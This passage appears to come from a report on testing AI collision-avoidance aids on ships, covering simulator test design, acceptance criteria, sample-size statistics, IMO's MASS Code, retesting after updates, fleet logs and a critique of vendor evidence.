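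Each officer sails 12 encounters with the aid, all in complex traffic:

| Scenario | Number | What happens | Safe response |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Correct advice | 8 | The aid proposes a safe turn. | Accept it, or make another safe turn |
| Wrong advice | 2 | The proposed turn leads towards a shoal or a second vessel. | Reject it and make a safe turn |
| Silent sensor loss | 1 | The radar stops picking up small echoes, without an alert. A wooden boat's light is visible two miles ahead. | Notice the light and take the wheel |
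| Late handover | 1 | In heavy rain at 8 knots, the aid detects a boat at one mile and sounds the alert. | Take the wheel and turn clear |

Two of the ten proposals are wrong, which matches the aid's record in complex traffic. The order of the proposals should differ from officer to officer. The officers should know that equipment may fail, as it may on any ship, but not what will fail or when. The instructor who talks to them during the test shouldn't know either, because a pause or a glance could reveal a failure. Someone who doesn't know which version of the aid was running should score the recordings.

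An officer who has just seen the aid fail will look harder for the next failure, so each officer's response to the first failure is the best guide to how officers will behave at sea. The designer should report the first-failure results separately.

Each officer also sails two encounters without the aid, one of them involving a similar wooden boat. Without this comparison, the designer could not tell whether an officer missed the boat because of the aid or would have missed it anyway.

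### Acceptance criteria for the three questions

The criteria follow the operator's three questions. The pass marks are invented, and a real company would have to justify its own.

| Question | Measure | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Can the aid handle this? | In ten paused scenes, the officer predicts whether the aid will show a boat, propose a turn or give a warning. | Every officer gets at least eight right. All 34 know that the aid may not show a small boat two miles away in heavy rain. |
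| What is it doing now? | At six unexpected pauses, the screens go blank. The officer names the active mode and the ship's next automatic action. | Both answers are right in at least 194 of the 204 pauses (95%). All 34 are right after a mode change that nobody commanded. |
| Can I take control in time? | In the late handover, the clock runs from the alert until the rudder follows the officer's order. | All 34 finish within the 90-second time budget and turn in a safe direction. |

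The second criterion requires both answers because knowing a mode's name isn't enough. The third includes the direction of the turn, since an officer who turned towards the boat after ten seconds would otherwise pass.

The designer should record the officers' times as well as the number of passes. For the same pass rate, the design has some margin if the slowest of the 34 officers took 60 seconds, but a tired officer would probably run out of time if several took 85 seconds.

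Wrong advice and silent sensor loss need their own criteria. For wrong advice, the designer can use the two reliance rates. For sensor loss, a fair criterion is that officers do at least as well with the aid as without it. A time limit also makes sense. At 27 knots, a boat first visible at two miles is 267 seconds away, which leaves 177 seconds after the 90 reserved for the manoeuvre. A time limit is less fair, though, because some officers would miss a faint light on any ship.

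Suppose 32 of the 34 officers turn in time without the aid, but only 27 do with it. Six officers fail only with the aid, one fails only without it, and one fails both times. If the aid made no difference, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur about one time in eight. The result therefore proves neither that the aid distracts officers from the window nor that it is safe, and the designer should review the recordings of the six officers who failed only with the aid before deciding anything.

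### How much 34 officers can show

A small test can reveal that a problem exists. If a confusing label misleads one officer in four, a trial with 12 officers has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one who misreads it. One clear failure is often enough reason to change a display.

Showing that failures are rare takes far more people. Suppose *n* independent trials produce no failures. The 95 per cent upper limit on the true failure rate, *p*, is the rate at which such a clean result would still occur one time in 20:

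(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small rates, *p* is roughly 3 / *n*. With 34 trials, this gives about 9 per cent, and the exact figure is 8.4 per cent.

| Independent trials, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---:|---:|
| 12 | 22% |
| 34 | 8.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Suppose each ship in a fleet of 20 has ten late handovers a year. At a failure rate of 8.4 per cent, about 17 of those 200 takeovers would fail. The fact that all 34 officers passed is therefore a reason to go on to the next stage of testing, but it doesn't justify removing the aid's fallback manoeuvre.

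Repeating trials with the same few people doesn't make a test more likely to include someone who misunderstands the controls. Ten officers could each complete 30 takeovers, 300 in total, without a failure. But if 10 per cent of all officers misunderstand the controls and would fail every time, there is a 35 per cent chance that the ten tested include none of them.

A criterion that allows no failures will also reject some good designs. If the true failure rate is only 2 per cent, all 34 officers will pass about half the time. If one officer fails, the limit rises to about 13 per cent, and the designer should find the cause, correct it and test again with new officers. Repeating the test without changing the design until everyone passes would be misleading, because a design with a failure rate of 8.4 per cent has nearly a 10 per cent chance of passing at least once in two attempts.

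Comparing accident rates with and without an aid requires an even larger sample. Suppose officers pass another vessel unsafely in 10 per cent of encounters without the aid and 5 per cent with it. A researcher would need roughly 430 independent encounters in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this improvement. Few simulator studies will be that large, so the evidence has to come from ships in service.

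### What IMO's Code requires

As of October 2026, the MASS Code is voluntary and leaves most of these decisions to the designer and the flag state. IMO distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its technical requirements, from validation, which checks that it is effective, dependable and safe in real operations. A ship's test plan should cover unexpected inputs, faults and fallback states. The tests may include simulation, but it "should not replace full-scale testing". A flag state can issue a provisional certificate that lets a ship operate with extra safeguards while these tests continue.

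The clearest requirement for testing with people is that remote operators should take an active part in validation, in "real-case scenarios", before the system gets its certificates. This requirement doesn't mention officers on board. Other provisions cover them in a general way, since the design should suit its expected users and the documents should let the flag state evaluate the operators' expected workload. But the testing provisions don't set a number of participants, an error rate or a time limit, so a maker could involve two remote operators in one successful demonstration and claim to have met the requirement.

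Saudi Arabia proposed adding provisions on human-automation interaction to the Code, but IMO's Maritime Safety Committee decided to consider them later, during the experience-building phase, in which governments apply the voluntary Code and report what happens. According to IMO's record of the May 2026 session, the working group ran out of time to discuss how this phase should work. The committee invited proposals for its next session, in December 2026, which should also produce a reporting template.

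The binding version may also arrive later than planned. Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested moving the version's entry into force from 2032 to 2036. The committee kept the 2032 date but accepted that it may have to reconsider. A company that installs an aid now will therefore need its own criteria for several years.

### Retesting after a change

Under the Code, a ship should have an additional survey after major changes to its autonomous or remote functions. These changes may include software updates that could affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. The company should also re-evaluate its concept of operations, the document describing how the ship will work, after any change in hardware, software, operation or management. If the change alters that document, the affected part of the risk assessment should be repeated. IMO gives the example of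 a shore centre that was approved for one ship and then takes on a second.

These provisions don't specifically require a new test with operators, and an update can mislead operators even if the aid still works as designed. Suppose the cargo ship's aid has usually proposed a turn about 12 minutes before the closest approach to a large ship. The officers have learned that if no proposal has appeared by ten minutes, they don't need to turn. An update then makes the aid wait until eight minutes, which makes its proposals slightly more accurate. But between ten and eight minutes, the officers will now take an empty screen to mean that they don't need to turn, even if the aid is about to propose one.

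Correcting a fault can have the same effect. If the old version often gave false warnings about fishing vessels, the officers may have learned to dismiss such warnings and could keep doing so after the makers fix the fault. The *Aratere*'s crew had a similar difficulty when habits from the old steering controls no longer worked on the new ones.

The makers can find many of these changes before anyone goes to sea by replaying recorded encounters through the old and new versions and listing every case in which the proposal, its timing or the alerts differ. An engineer might consider most of the differences harmless, so an experienced officer should also read the list and consider what someone used to the old version would do in each case.

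The next test should include officers who have used the old version for several months and, for comparison, newcomers, who have nothing to unlearn. If both groups do badly, the new design is probably confusing in itself. If only the experienced officers do badly, an old habit is the more likely cause, and they need to practice in situations where that habit gives the wrong result rather than just read a message describing the update.

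Not every change needs testing with all 34 officers, and a spelling correction on a settings page doesn't need testing with any. Any change to a mode, an alert, a control or the way control transfers should go back to the simulator, even if it takes only a few lines of code. The designer should also repeat some tests of functions that were not supposed to change.

The company then has to decide whether to update its ships all at once or in stages. If officers move between ships with different versions, they will have to remember which one they are using. Updating the whole fleet at once avoids this, but exposes every ship to any mistake in the update. A reasonable compromise is to try the update on one or two ships with fixed crews for a few weeks, then update the others quickly.

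### Logs from ships in service

Logs can supply the large samples that simulator tests lack. If each of 20 ships records one transfer of steering a week, the fleet will have logged 300 in 15 weeks. Most of them will be routine, so they will show whether the controls work but not how officers perform in an emergency.

| Event | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| Every proposal | Software version, active mode, tracked vessels, proposed turn and the aid's confidence; whether the officer accepted, changed, rejected or ignored it, and how quickly |
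| Every override | What the officer did, what the aid was doing, and whether an alert came first |
| Every transfer of control | Who or what started it, when the request came, when the rudder or engine responded, and the reason for any failure |
| Every small boat | Distance at first detection, weather, and which sensor found it |
| The whole voyage | Hours in each mode, type of water, traffic, and any sensor that stopped working |

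The last row is needed to interpret the others. Three failed transfers in 400 is a different problem from three in ten, and one hour of automatic steering in a crowded strait isn't comparable with one hour in mid-ocean. In *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, published by the trade association Shipping Australia, Shahbakhsh (2026) recommends recording the time spent in each mode and whether the ship was on a trial, a demonstration or a commercial voyage. She warns that evidence from promotional trials under close control could create false confidence, and wants the records to include near misses and failed transfers.

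Someone has to review a random sample of encounters and judge whether each proposal was right, because a high acceptance rate in the logs doesn't show that operators are relying on the aid appropriately. The sample should include accepted proposals, since reviewers would otherwise miss mistakes that operators accepted but that happened to cause no harm.

Logs also omit any boat that the aid never detected. The best clue to a missed boat is an officer taking the wheel when the aid has given no alert or proposal. The system should save the radar and camera recordings for the several minutes before every such takeover, so that a reviewer can look for what the officer saw. Officers should also be able to add a short explanation, and Shahbakhsh recommends collecting written accounts alongside the numbers.

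The Code requires systems to keep their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the ship's operations and its automated decisions. Thirty days may be enough for an accident investigation, but it is too short for finding a rare fault. The company should copy the records ashore and keep them at least until it has compared several software versions.

The company should also decide in advance what will trigger action. If a transfer fails unexpectedly, the company should investigate before the next voyage through narrow water, since crews on both the *Aratere* and the *Radisson* had experienced failed transfers before their accidents. If it uses the logs to punish officers for overriding the aid, they will soon override it less often and the logs will become less informative.

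### Evidence on AI watchkeeping aids in service

Companies already have a good deal of data of this kind, but they have published very little that outsiders can check. The container-ship owner Seaspan has expanded its use of a watchkeeping aid made by the Israeli company Orca AI from limited trials to 100 ships. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* (10 September 2026) reports that real-world test data suggest such systems can reduce collision risk, but it gives no collision or near-miss figures.

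The article's main source is Torsten Pedersen, who oversaw the expansion at Seaspan and now runs ship management for the shipping company CMA CGM's own fleet. His team used Orca AI's data to study manoeuvres on arrival and departure, gave captains feedback and recognised the best performers. According to the article, safety improved immediately. The data also gave the company specifics to discuss with local pilots, whose decisions accounted for some of the risky patterns.

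The article doesn't describe the method, but the comparison seems to be of the same ships before and after the feedback. Over the same period, the captains had the aid, received feedback and knew that the company was watching, and any of these changes could have improved their manoeuvres. If managers gave most of the feedback to captains who had just had a bad month, some improvement would probably have followed anyway. The account is better evidence that reviewing voyages with captains helps than that the aid's alerts help during a watch.

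The data came from the vendor's own system, and the other person quoted is Orca AI's chief executive, who has an interest in sales. Pedersen is a customer, but he had championed the project. Their claims may still be true, but with sources like these the public is more likely to hear about the successful ships than about those whose crews ignored the aid, and nobody can correct for that without figures. Both men said that the technology would not replace skilled seafarers, which is a more modest claim than a vendor might make.

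Other recent claims have similar gaps. Marine Link's *Tech Talk* (2026) reports that the German company Anschütz validated its collision-avoidance system in more than 250 scenarios in busy, narrow waters such as the Kiel Fjord. The company said every function performed excellently. If that meant 250 independent scenarios without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate in those conditions would be about 1.2 per cent. But the article doesn't define a failure or report how many occurred, and the result would measure the system's performance rather than how well people supervise it.

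Another company, Robosys, worked with the Australian Maritime College to compare its software's routes with those of human navigators in a simulator. Participants tried to identify which routes people had chosen. The software's choices fell in the middle of the range, and Robosys's strategy chief said the exercise was building trust. As in the Chalmers trials, resembling human navigators isn't a measure of safety. An exercise that raises trust without testing how people respond to a wrong route could worsen over-reliance.

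Such aids are still worth trying because serious collisions between merchant ships showed no sign of decreasing, according to the July 2025 annual report of the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, cited by Marine Link. The investigators described people as poor monitors who find other things to do when understimulated, and noted that crews can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them. An aid with good alerts might help compensate for poor monitoring, but not if crews switch the alerts off.

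A fleet of 100 ships is large enough for a much better test. The owner could choose 50 ships at random to receive the aid first and install it on the others six months later. A university or classification society could then count close passes in both groups from AIS records, which exist whether or not a ship has the aid. Suppose each ship without the aid has two close passes a month, so that its group has 600 in six months. If the group with the aid had only 480, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance, unless a few captains accounted for most of the close passes.

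The count of close passes should include every ship assigned the aid, even if the crew turned the aid off. The count would miss small boats without AIS, so the researchers would also need camera recordings from a sample of ships in both groups. The vendor could supply and maintain the equipment, but someone else should choose the ships, define a close pass before the trial begins and publish the result whatever it is.
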